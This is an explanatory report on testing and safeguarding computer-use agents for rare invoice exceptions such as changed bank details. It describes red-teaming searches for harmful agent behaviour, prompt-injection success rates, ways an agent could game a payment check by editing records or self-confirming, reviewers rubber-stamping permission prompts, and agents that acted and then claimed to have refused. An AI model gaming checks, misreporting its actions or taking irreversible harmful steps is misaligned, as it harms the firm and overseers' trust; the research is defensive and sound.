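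The company could count every payment to a new account without verification as a failure, even if the account is genuine. If one in ten changes is a forgery, this definition gives testers ten times as many informative cases as counting only payments to forgers. Liu and Feng similarly argue that data on rare events should include near misses as well as crashes. But the company can write this definition only after it knows that changed bank details matter. An automated search can then find new ways for the agent to skip the check, but it won't discover an unknown business rule.

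### A search for harm in computer-use agents

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built AutoElicit, which automatically searches for harmless instructions that lead computer-use agents to cause harm. It starts with a harmless OSWorld task. A language model proposes a plausible harm and a small change to the instruction that might lead to it. Other models check that the new instruction is still realistic and harmless, and then the agent attempts the task. If no harm occurs, the system revises the instruction and tries again, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the user wanted an account with limited access, and the agent enabled password login for the whole system.

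The researchers created 361 starting points from 66 tasks. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search produced harm from up to 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those in tasks involving several applications. The original tasks behind these results had caused no harm in five ordinary runs. The researchers then tried 117 harmful examples, which people had confirmed, on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% caused harm at least once in three attempts. The highest rate was for OpenCUA-72B, an agent trained on recorded demonstrations.

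These percentages describe how well the search worked, not how often agents cause harm in normal use, because the system kept changing the instructions until something went wrong. The automatic judge also made mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful cases they checked and agreed with 98% of the harmless verdicts in a sample of 50.

AutoElicit would need changes before it could search for invoice exceptions. It looks for deliberate actions towards a harmful result and excludes ordinary mistakes, so it might not count an agent overlooking a new account number. It also varies the user's instruction, but a clerk receives the same instruction to pay whether or not the bank details have changed. The search would have to vary the invoices and supplier records instead.

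### How many tests are enough?

A search may find one serious mistake quickly, but showing that mistakes are rare takes many more tests. It takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic gives the chance that a log contains no example of a rare case.

| Tests, all successful | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
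|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one test fails, the company needs about 4,700 tests to reach the same limit of 1 in 1,000. To collect 3,000 real invoices with changed bank details, it would have to process about 6 million invoices. At 500 invoices a month, that would take 1,000 years, so testers would have to construct the cases.

The company may not need such a low failure rate. Suppose skipping a check costs 2,000 dollars on average, as in the previous section. If the agent skips 1 in 100 checks, the expected loss is about one cent per invoice, or 60 dollars a year for a department that handles 6,000. About 300 successful tests would support that standard. A stricter one makes sense if a single loss could ruin the company, or if forgers might learn to exploit the agent.

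The calculation applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the constructed invoices cover 90% of the ways changed details appear in real work, and the agent always fails on the other 10%. Its true failure rate is at least 10%, even if it passes all 3,000 tests. Testers could mix constructed invoices with the few real ones and ask clerks to tell them apart. If the clerks can do this easily, the agent may be able to as well. Even realistic invoices would leave out any variation nobody thought to construct.

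Running an agent on the same invoice many times can reveal unreliable behaviour, though it doesn't replace testing on different invoices. An agent that fails on an invoice 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a single test. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which lightly tested prompts should get extra runs.

When tests are expensive, it also helps to concentrate on cases where failure would have serious consequences. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tried this with 824 recorded attempts by a GPT-4o agent at 70 airline service scenarios. It scored the impact of failure from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. The method estimates each scenario's failure rate from its features and earlier results. To allow for uncertainty in that estimate, it draws a plausible rate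 at random for each scenario. It then multiplies each rate by the scenario's impact score and tests the scenario with the highest result.

With 50 tests, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a search with perfect knowledge of the results would have found, while testing the scenarios in equal proportions found 25%. A simpler rule that usually chose the highest product of impact and observed failure rate found 82%, so most of the benefit didn't require the more elaborate method. But the measure counts repeated failures of the same scenario, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the search found many different weaknesses. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few tests has not been shown to be safe.

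### Reporting success by kind of case

An overall success rate can hide complete failure on an exception. The table shows possible results for 20,000 invoices, using the same average costs.

| Kind of invoice | Number | Handled correctly | Success rate | Cost per mistake | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19,990 | 19,980 | 99.95% | $5 | $50 |
| Changed bank details | 10 | 0 | 0% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
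| All | 20,000 | 19,980 | 99.90% | – | $20,050 |

The agent handles 99.9% of invoices correctly but never verifies changed bank details, and the ten mistakes that result account for almost the entire cost. A useful coverage report would therefore list the success rate for each kind of case, how often it occurs in real work, and the cost of a mistake. It would also state the number of independent tests, how many used constructed cases, and the highest failure rate consistent with the results. A kind of case that appeared in the incident register or an interview but never in a test should have its own row, marked as untested.

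Dividing test results into many kinds of cases creates a risk of false alarms. Suppose an agent handles each of 100 kinds correctly 90% of the time, and testers try each kind 20 times. About one kind will show a success rate of 70% or less by chance alone. Testers should therefore confirm an apparent weakness on new cases before they act on it.

In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) divided 80 tasks into two equal sets, one for finding differences between agent designs and the other for confirming them. With the Qwen3-8B model, adding planning and verification raised success by 3.75 percentage points on the first set but made no difference on the second. The second set's 40 tasks were too few to rule out a modest benefit. The method covers only the types of task already in the benchmark, so it can't estimate success on types that are missing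 from it.

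## Can generated cases, rewards or written rules supply what is missing?

Once a company knows that its agent pays invoices with changed bank details without calling the supplier, it can try to add the missing check by generating more examples of such invoices, rewarding the agent for good outcomes as it practises on them, or writing a rule. These methods can add behaviour that no clerk demonstrated, but someone still has to decide what the right action is.

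### New tasks modelled on rare ones

Jung and colleagues used Kimi-K2.5 to generate more trajectories like the 2,065 with rare combinations of applications described in the previous section. They gave it the goals and summaries of those trajectories as examples and had it write new tasks. Their system shows the model a prepared desktop and a description of its files and programs. The model proposes a goal and the conditions needed to achieve it, such as a certain spreadsheet being on the desktop. For part of the dataset, the same model then checks each condition under a separate prompt and tries again if one fails. Finally, Kimi-K2.5 carries out the task itself and reports whether it succeeded.

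The 353 new trajectories were more complex than those in the full training set. They averaged 4.8 switches between applications instead of 2.0, and 35 actions instead of 27. Some combinations of applications, such as a browser, a file manager and a terminal, each made up less than 0.1% of the full set but between 0.6% and 2.0% of the new trajectories. Jung and colleagues don't report how much the new trajectories changed the agent's success. The complete dataset has 93,000 trajectories, so its good result on OSWorld is little evidence of what these 353 contributed.

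The company could generate new tasks from its ten recorded telephone checks in the same way. The generator might invent a supplier that announces its new bank by letter, or one that has merged with another firm. This would add variety, which repeating the ten records can't do. But the person or model performing the new tasks has to do them correctly. If Kimi-K2.5 paid the new account without calling and reported success, the dataset would gain an incorrect example that looked correct.

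Checking the conditions could also remove useful cases. Jung and colleagues want to reject impossible tasks because they waste computing time and can teach an agent to invent files. But an agent for the accounts department also needs examples where it should leave an invoice unpaid.

### Generated screens with known answers

A program that draws a screen sets the position of everything on it, so it can supply correct answers without a demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues used this method to generate about 50 million examples of clicking, dragging and drawing. For spreadsheets, they collected tables, had a language model vary their structure, blanked out many of the cells and applied thousands of visual styles. For text, they drew words in 2,500 fonts on about 200 backgrounds and recorded the position of every character. Language models, mainly OpenAI's o3, then turned the images and positions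 into instructions with matching mouse actions. o3 could also calculate new positions, such as where to drag an arrow so that its tip would touch the top of an ellipse.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of varied data by adding one kind at a time. The scores are success rates in per cent.

| Training data | Examples (millions) | CUActSpot average | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons and fields | 2.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
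| + text | 3.0 | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| + tables | 4.0 | 22.5 | 19.7 |
| + shapes | 5.0 | 28.5 | 23.1 |
| + photographs | 6.0 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| + human demonstrations | 6.5 | 37.1 | 24.6 |

The number of examples also more than tripled, so variety may not explain the whole rise. But more examples alone would probably not have produced it, because adding more of a single kind soon stopped helping. Much of each gain was in the category just added. Text examples raised the score for text from 6.3% to 31.3%, and shapes raised the score for shapes from 10.9% to 25.0%. Adding shapes also raised the score for photographs from 9.5% to 16.7%. When the researchers added tables, though, the score for buttons and fields fell from 34.2% to 23.7%.

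The finished model succeeded at least once at 27 of the 33 narrow types of task in CUActSpot, although the generated data covered only 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it combined skills it had learned separately, such as working with text and with images. They also warn that learning to click on filled spreadsheet cells doesn't teach a model to click on empty ones. Varied data may therefore not help with a particular exception unless it includes whatever makes that case different.

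For invoices, that difference is easy to generate. A program could create thousands of invoices and supplier records, change the account number on half of the invoices, and label exactly which ones needed a call. It could also produce pairs of invoices that differed only in one digit of the account number. An agent couldn't tell these apart by the currency or the supplier's logo, so it would have to learn to compare the account numbers. But a programmer must first decide that a mismatch calls for a check. If the program always showed the new number in the same box, the agent might still miss one at the bottom of an email.

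### Alternative decisions at recorded steps

Developers can also keep the recorded situations and add other possible actions. He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, started with 312 Windows tasks that two people recorded in a day. For each recorded step, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the task, the screenshot and the person's earlier actions, and collected nine alternative decisions about what to do next, with reasoning. They did not carry out these decisions. This produced about 27,000 training examples.

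They used these examples to train Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general model, and called the result PC Agent-E. On a test of 141 Windows tasks, the original model completed 14.9%. Training on the human recordings alone raised that to 17.2%, and adding the alternatives raised it to 36.0%. Claude completed 32.6%. Another copy of the Qwen model, trained instead on 3,120 complete trajectories by Claude, completed 26.2%. He and colleagues suggest that the human recordings helped because each alternative started from a point on a successful path, so Claude's mistakes could not accumulate.

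This method adds actions but no new situations, so it can't help with an exception missing from the log, and it could weaken one that is recorded there. He and colleagues assume that a task usually has several good solutions. That is reasonable for opening a file, but at the screen with a new account number, one option is to telephone and another is to pay without checking. If Claude suggested paying in six of its nine alternatives, only four of the ten training actions for that screen would be calls. An agent that took the most likely action would then pay, even though the clerk had called every time.

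PC Agent-E also became less likely to recognise impossible tasks. On OSWorld, its success on possible tasks rose from 4.4% to 10.9%, but it identified only 19 of the 30 impossible ones, while the original model identified 26. He et al. argue that weak agents do well on impossible tasks because they give up often, so these tasks measure little skill. That may explain the original model's high score, but an agent that gives up less often still needs to learn when to give up.

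### Rewards for good outcomes

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a demonstration of the right action, because it strengthens whichever attempts earn the best rewards. In *Qwen-CUA*, training compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + δ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

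Suppose an agent handles the same forged invoice eight times. In one attempt it calls the supplier, learns of the forgery and leaves the invoice unpaid, which earns a reward of 1. In the other seven it pays and earns 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage A is about 2.6 for the call and −0.4 for each payment. Training will make the call more likely, even if no clerk in the log ever made one.

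The agent has to try the call at least once, though. If all eight attempts end in payment, every A is zero and the agent learns nothing. The developers of Qwen-CUA avoid wasting computation on such tasks by running eight trials of each and keeping only those where the agent succeeds at least once but not every time. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of keeping the task is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

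For an agent that calls with probability 0.001, as in the second section, this is 0.8%. At a probability of 0.1, it is 57%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on behaviour that the agent already tries occasionally, and a few demonstrations may be necessary to get it started. The Qwen-CUA developers have stronger models produce some of these demonstrations for tasks that the agent still can't do.

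The exception must also occur in the practice tasks. If the roughly 40,000 tasks used for Qwen-CUA were all invoices arriving at their natural rates, about 20 would have changed bank details and about two would be forged, with a 14% chance of no forgeries. Developers can add as many forgeries as they like, but only if they know that forgeries matter.

### Scoring the telephone check

The reward has to distinguish a careful payment from a careless one. In *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each task together with a program that checks the result, and corrects any errors found when the program runs on a test computer. A computer-use agent then tries the task, and people inspect cases where the program's verdicts often differ from those of a separate scoring model. The resulting agent, EvoCUA-32B, completed 56.7% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 45.0% for OpenCUA-72B,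 which learned from demonstrations. The two agents differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of practice alone.

Xue and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the final state of the computer passes the check and 0 otherwise. If the supplier really has changed banks, a check that tested only for a completed payment would give the reward whether or not the agent had called. The developers could also require a name in the verification field, but an agent might then earn the reward by typing a name without calling anyone.

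Simulating people is a better solution. Some of the tasks in *Qwen-CUA* leave out necessary information, which a simulated user reveals only if the agent asks. A simulated supplier could likewise confirm some changes and deny others when asked. The reward would be 1 for paying a genuine invoice or holding a forged one, and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent does | Genuine change | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
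| Always pays | 1 | 0 |
| Never pays | 0 | 1 |
| Calls and acts on the answer | 1 | 1 |

Only an agent that calls can earn the full reward on both kinds of invoice. If one change in ten is a forgery, always paying earns 0.9 on average, so the advantage of calling is small. If half are forgeries, always paying earns 0.5 and the advantage is much larger. The two kinds of invoice must otherwise look alike, or the agent could learn to spot the artificial forgeries without calling.

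This works in a copy of the payment system, where the developers decide which invoices are forged. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that a reliable signal of success is rarely available on real desktops. *PRO-CUA* (2026) uses a model to score individual steps, so an agent can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. On three web benchmarks, this worked better than imitating only the successful attempts. For invoices, though, the scoring model would have to score paying a new account without a call as a mistake, even when the payment goes through.

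### Rewards in difficult driving situations

Driving research offers better evidence on how rewards affect difficult cases. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy for Waymo, a self-driving car company, on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Training looked for the policy that maximised

E[Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

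The first term is the expected total reward in simulation. R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The second term is behaviour cloning on the recordings, and λ sets its weight. The reward was a simple penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Both terms guide the policy in ordinary traffic, but in situations unlike the recordings the policy has to rely mainly on the reward.

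Lu and colleagues sorted test scenes by how likely an existing driving system was to crash or nearly crash in them. In the hardest group, combining imitation with a reward led to over 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone. When they trained on only the hardest 1% of recordings, behaviour cloning did significantly worse than with all the data, while the combined method still worked well. Emphasising hard cases may therefore be safer when a reward also penalises what the policy should avoid.

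The study used difficulty as a substitute for rarity, so its results don't directly show how much rewards help with rare cases. The other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the policy's car.

Later work tries to add more dangerous situations to training. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026) train a second network to make scenes harder for the current policy in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*. This network can change the speed of other road users, when they appear, or the car's own starting state. It learns from how much more dangerous the drive becomes, measured by distances, collisions and the like. In the harder stage of a driving test, the resulting policy scored 96.7% for avoiding collisions, 2.2% better than the previous best. The policy also learned more from changes aimed at its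 weaknesses than from random ones.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses real interventions instead. When a human expert takes over from a driving model, the developers train the model on the expert's actions, then rebuild the scene in simulation so the model can practise there. An accounts department could do the same with invoices where a clerk stopped the agent.

A penalty for collisions covers many situations that nobody has listed. Office work has no equally simple penalty. A penalty for losing money comes close, but a company may not discover a forged invoice until weeks after paying it, and a simulator can't penalise the payment unless someone has built forgery into it. A program that alters scenes can also vary only what its designers let it vary. If it could change an invoice's amount, currency and layout but not the account number, it would never reveal that the agent pays invoices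 with forged account numbers, which could be its most expensive weakness.

### Instructions for the agent

The company could tell the agent to call the supplier, using the phone number on file, whenever an invoice has a new account number. This takes almost no work and requires no training. Written instructions also work for rules that exist only in one firm, such as requiring a second signature for a certain subsidiary, which the agent would not learn even from a large pool of other firms' recordings.

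Whether the agent will follow the instruction is less certain. In *Lost in Recovery*, an explicit procedure greatly improved agents' recovery from errors, but in *Just Do It!?*, instructions to reflect helped little. The procedure may have helped more because it names particular steps, while general advice leaves the agent to work them out. None of these experiments measured how often an agent follows a rule that applies to 1 case in 2,000.

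Training on recordings may make such a rule harder to follow. An agent that has learned from thousands of ordinary payments could ignore an instruction to call, just as the *Game-TARS* agent pressed its usual keys despite its instructions. ByteDance addressed that problem by changing the keys during training. Developers could similarly vary the procedures for invoices, generating tasks in which some companies require a call, others require a second signature, and others accept the change. The agent could then succeed only by reading each company's procedure.

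Other text on the screen can also override an agent's instructions. A forger could write on the invoice that the company has already confirmed the new account by telephone. In a test reported in *Qwen-CUA*, attacks that planted malicious instructions in web applications succeeded 16.4% of the time against Qwen-CUA and 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.8. The results show that the risk depends heavily on the agent, although the attacks were not forged invoices.

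### Checks in the payment software

A software check doesn't depend on the agent noticing or remembering anything. Before each payment, the system could compare the account number with the supplier's record and block the payment if they differ, unless an employee has confirmed the change. Lu and colleagues mention driving systems with a similar safeguard, in which fixed rules can override a learned policy to keep the car safe.

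In the previous section's example, an agent that never verified the ten changed accounts cost the company 20,000 dollars. An instruction that it followed 80% of the time would reduce the loss to 4,000 dollars. A check that stopped all ten payments would reduce it to little more than the cost of ten telephone calls.

The check has to cover every route to the payment. If the agent can edit supplier records, it might enter the new account number first, and the two numbers would then match. If it can fill in the confirmation itself, it could do so without calling. Reinforcement learning that rewards completed payments could make this worse, because it strengthens any sequence of actions that gets past the block. The software should therefore apply the same rule to changes in supplier records and accept confirmation only from an employee's account.

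Software also can't check anything that is missing from its data. It can compare two account numbers, but it can't detect that a supplier is in a dispute with the company if the clerk only heard about it over lunch. An instruction can describe such a situation in ordinary language, but the agent still needs a way to find out that it has arisen.

### Exceptions that nobody has identified

Generated cases, rewards and written rules all work for changed bank details because the company knows that these changes require a call. An exception that nobody has identified can be covered only if a generator happens to produce it. If a language model included such an exception in one task out of 100,000, a set of 93,000 tasks would have about a 61% chance of containing it at least once. But a model that doesn't recognise the exception will probably demonstrate the wrong action or write a check that rewards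 it.

A general model has a better chance with exceptions that are common knowledge, such as invoice fraud. It may generate a forged invoice and handle it correctly. But it can't infer that one company requires a second signature for a certain subsidiary. It might generate an invoice from that subsidiary by chance, approve it with one signature, and add another bad example to the training data.

Broader rules can cover some exceptions that their writers did not think of. A rule to confirm any change in where money goes would apply to wages and refunds as well as invoices. Such a rule also causes more unnecessary checks. If it applied to 1 payment in 100 instead of 1 in 2,000, staff would make 200 checks for every 20,000 payments. At five dollars each, the checks would cost 1,000 dollars, far less than the 20,000 dollars lost to a single forged invoice.

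## When should the agent hand a case to a person?

An agent that detects that something may be wrong can stop and pass the case to a person, even if it can't handle the exception itself. This *handover* can cover cases that are missing from both the log and the written rules, provided the agent stops before it does something it can't undo.

### Comparing the risk with the cost of review

Handing over is worthwhile when

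p · C > r

Here p is the probability that the agent's next action is a mistake, C is the cost of that mistake, and r the cost of a review. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the same rule in words and adds a third option, which is to gather more information if it is likely to change the decision. For example, the agent could open the supplier's file before interrupting anyone.

If a review costs 5 dollars and a mistake costs 50,000, the agent should hand the case to a person whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the mistake is a wrong cost code that costs 5 dollars to correct, a review would never save money. The right threshold therefore depends on the action. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) criticises computer-use agents for applying the same confidence threshold to a "Confirm Delete" button as to a "Next" button.

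Suppose 1 in 2,000 invoices has changed bank details, the agent pays these invoices without checking, and each such payment loses 50,000 dollars. Without review, the expected loss is 25 dollars per invoice, though it would be lower in practice because most changes are genuine. Reviewing every invoice for 5 dollars each would be cheaper if reviewers caught every mistake, but then the agent would save little work.

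A detector that catches 95% of the exceptions and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary invoices does much better. For 20,000 invoices, the expected numbers are:

| | Changed bank details | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 19,590 |

The detector cuts the expected loss from 25 dollars per invoice to about 1.25 dollars, and reviewing its alarms adds only about 0.10 dollars per invoice. Only 2.3% of the alarms are right, about one in 43, but each alarm still represents an expected loss of about 1,160 dollars, far more than a review costs.

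### When reviewers stop looking closely

People who see 42 false alarms for each real one may start approving everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid testers and Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

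Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an accounts department would. But its usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests, although most of those are probably safe. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

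Reviewers can make an effort and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks with easily missed defects as on tasks whose defects were easier to spot. A reviewer who sees only the agent's completed payment form could similarly miss a changed account number, so the handover should show the old and new numbers side by side.

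If reviewers catch a fraction v of the mistakes passed to them, the rule becomes p · C · v > r, and the whole system catches only 0.95 · v of the exceptions. At v = 0.5, the expected loss rises from 1.25 dollars per invoice to about 13. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, it would be about 22 dollars, close to the 25 the company would lose without review.

A less sensitive detector may then be better. Suppose one catches 80% of the exceptions but flags only 0.2% of ordinary invoices, so one alarm in six is real. If reviewers stayed alert enough to catch 90% of the mistakes, the expected loss would be about 7 dollars. The company can measure v by planting known exceptions among the cases it sends for review.

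### Signals that a case needs review

The policy's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to obtain. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier agent, OS-Kairos, that gives each action a confidence score and asks for help when the score is too low. But, as with active learning, this signal misses mistakes that the policy makes confidently, such as paying a new account. Confidence is also hard to verify at the level this example requires, because confirming that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successful tests.

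Another signal is how different the case is from the training data, which an agent called GEM uses to decide when to request help. This suits exceptions that were never recorded, but it may miss an exception that the agent saw and learned badly. For example, ten recorded telephone checks could be enough to make changed bank details look familiar. Neither signal is reliable when the information that decides the case isn't on the screen.

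Unusual cases are often harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a robot monitor that detects anomalies, then uses a vision-language model to discard those that don't threaten the task. A similar filter for invoices would have to keep consequential anomalies, such as a new account number.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

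*Conformal prediction* turns such a score into an alarm with a known error rate. The developer collects scores from N ordinary cases and chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, α. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful robot runs and an α of 5%, so the threshold is the score in position 19, the highest.

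If the next successful run comes from the same source as those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new run sets off a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20. This requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. A new version of the payment software could break this assumption by making every screen look unusual.

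*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a failure detector that also learns only from successful robot runs. Its statistical guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. An accounts department could guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 2% with as few as 49 ordinary invoices and no examples of exceptions. A detector that ignored account numbers would still meet that guarantee, but it might never flag an invoice with a changed account number.

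A related method, *conformal risk control*, limits harm instead. In Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, a separate model gives each action that a phone agent proposes a risk score between 0 and 1. The agent acts only if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. From n actions that already have labels for harm, the method chooses the highest τ for which

(H(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where H(τ) is the number of harmful actions that the threshold would let through. With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, it could let through nine. If new actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, the expected rate of harmful actions carried out is at most α, as a share of all the actions the agent proposes.

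This average can be low even when the agent fails on every case in a rare group. An agent that mishandles every invoice with changed bank details makes a harmful mistake on only 0.05% of invoices, a twentieth of the 1% limit. If it made no other harmful mistakes, the guarantee could still hold with a threshold that let every payment through.

To guarantee missing no more than 5% of invoices with changed details, the company would need at least 19 labelled examples to calibrate a separate threshold for them, because 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. A log of 20,000 invoices contains about ten. The company would also have to identify these invoices first, and it could then write a rule for them instead.

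### Why recordings rarely teach an agent to ask

An experienced clerk seldom needs help with an invoice, so the log of her work contains few questions for an agent to imitate. She may also ask a colleague in person, which the recorder misses. Her questions reflect the gaps in her own knowledge, which may differ from the agent's. She may know a supplier well enough to recognise its new bank without asking, while the agent lacks that knowledge. An agent that copied her perfectly would ask only when she was unsure, even if it needed help in other cases.

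Developers can train agents to ask a person when they should. Wu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots, and in about 60% of them the agent should ask a question, for example because information was missing or an action was sensitive. An agent trained on this data identified the type of situation correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% to 61% for existing agents. On screens with missing information, the trained agent took the right step 73% of the time and the best existing agent 21%, although the reported percentages suggest that the test had only about 14 such screens.

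Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested the same skill in programming and database queries. They hid three to five necessary details in each of 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person. The four models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the details, but 1% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. Rewarding a smaller model for useful questions during training improved its questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of work.

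Telling agents to ask more can also lead them to ask more needless questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), phone agents asked for at most 44.3% of the information that only the user had, and between 60% and 77% of their questions were necessary. With a separate clarification step, they obtained more information and succeeded more often, but a larger share of their questions were needless.

### Stopping before an irreversible action

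Some benchmarks test whether agents seek approval as well as information. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in nine simulated applications, where an agent may have to clarify a request, report that it is impossible, or confirm a costly action, such as a purchase whose price has risen. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but 78.1% when it received the user's knowledge in advance. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in the conversation with the user.

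Agents can also stop too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that are identical except for one detail, which makes acting wrong in one of the two. Averaged over 17 models, agents were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have stopped. The best model got both tasks in a pair right only 59.5% of the time. Models were no more careful with actions that changed something than with requests for information. In 115 runs, an agent acted and then claimed to have refused. In one task, three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars, and the transfers failed only because the simulated balance was too low.

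*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the clerk's problem. Each of its 600 tasks ends in an irreversible confirmation that is harmful only because of facts on different screens. In one, an email requests a spa booking for a woman who, according to her record, should avoid water above 38 °C, and another page lists the spa's water temperature as 40 °C. An agent has to combine such facts much as it would compare an invoice with the supplier's file. Each task also has a harmless version.

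| Agent | Carried out the harm | Carried it out after the user stated the danger | Completed the harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 82.2% | 71.6% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with extended reasoning | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

OpenCUA-32B, which learned from human demonstrations, barely responded to a warning in its instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided every harm but stopped on 20.9% of the harmless tasks. At that rate, it would hand about 4,200 of 20,000 ordinary invoices to a person. If it also caught all ten invoices with changed details, the reviews would cost about $1.05 per invoice, which is less than the detector by this estimate. But reviewers would see more than 400 false alarms for each invoice with changed details.

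Zhou and colleagues found that asking DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the final page whether to go ahead reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points, or 12 with extended reasoning. The model often failed to use facts it had read in an earlier email. In a separate test, DeepSeek models with extended reasoning received all the relevant pages together and said to stop on at least 90% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. A separate checker that receives the invoice and the supplier's file together may therefore work better than asking the agent to reconsider.

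### A detector or a fixed rule?

For changed bank details, a fixed rule is better than any of these detectors. If the payment software runs the previous section's check, 20,000 invoices lead to ten reviews, which cost 50 dollars in total. The detector leads to about 409 reviews, which cost about 2,050 dollars, and still misses one exception in 20. If one change in ten is a forgery, reviewers find one forgery per ten reviews with the rule and about one per 430 with the detector.

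The rule works well because it is narrow. *Coati* (2026) describes a phone agent with a much broader trigger. Before the agent taps any button labelled "submit", "send", "confirm" or "pay", a fast model checks whether the screen shows every value the task requires. Doubtful cases go to a slower model. If a person had to make that check in the accounts department, they would have to review every payment.

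Hand-written rules can also do badly across many applications. In Feng and colleagues' test on 150 harmful phone tasks, an agent with such rules had a harm rate of 24.4% and an unnecessary intervention rate of 46.2%, compared with 4.4% and 19.2% with CORA. Feng and colleagues blame rules that don't fit varied screen layouts, but that doesn't explain why the same agent had a harm rate of only 3.6% with no safeguard. CORA's harm rate was also higher than that, although CORA was far more accurate about when to intervene.

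A learned detector is most useful for exceptions that no rule covers. Suppose an unidentified exception affects 1 invoice in 10,000 and costs 5,000 dollars. A detector that caught half of these cases would save an average of 0.25 dollars per invoice processed. If it also flagged 2% of ordinary invoices, the reviews would cost an average of 0.10 dollars per invoice processed, so the detector would be worth having if the reviewers stayed alert. If the exception cost only 1,000 dollars, the detector would save 0.05 dollars per invoice, which is less than the reviews would cost.
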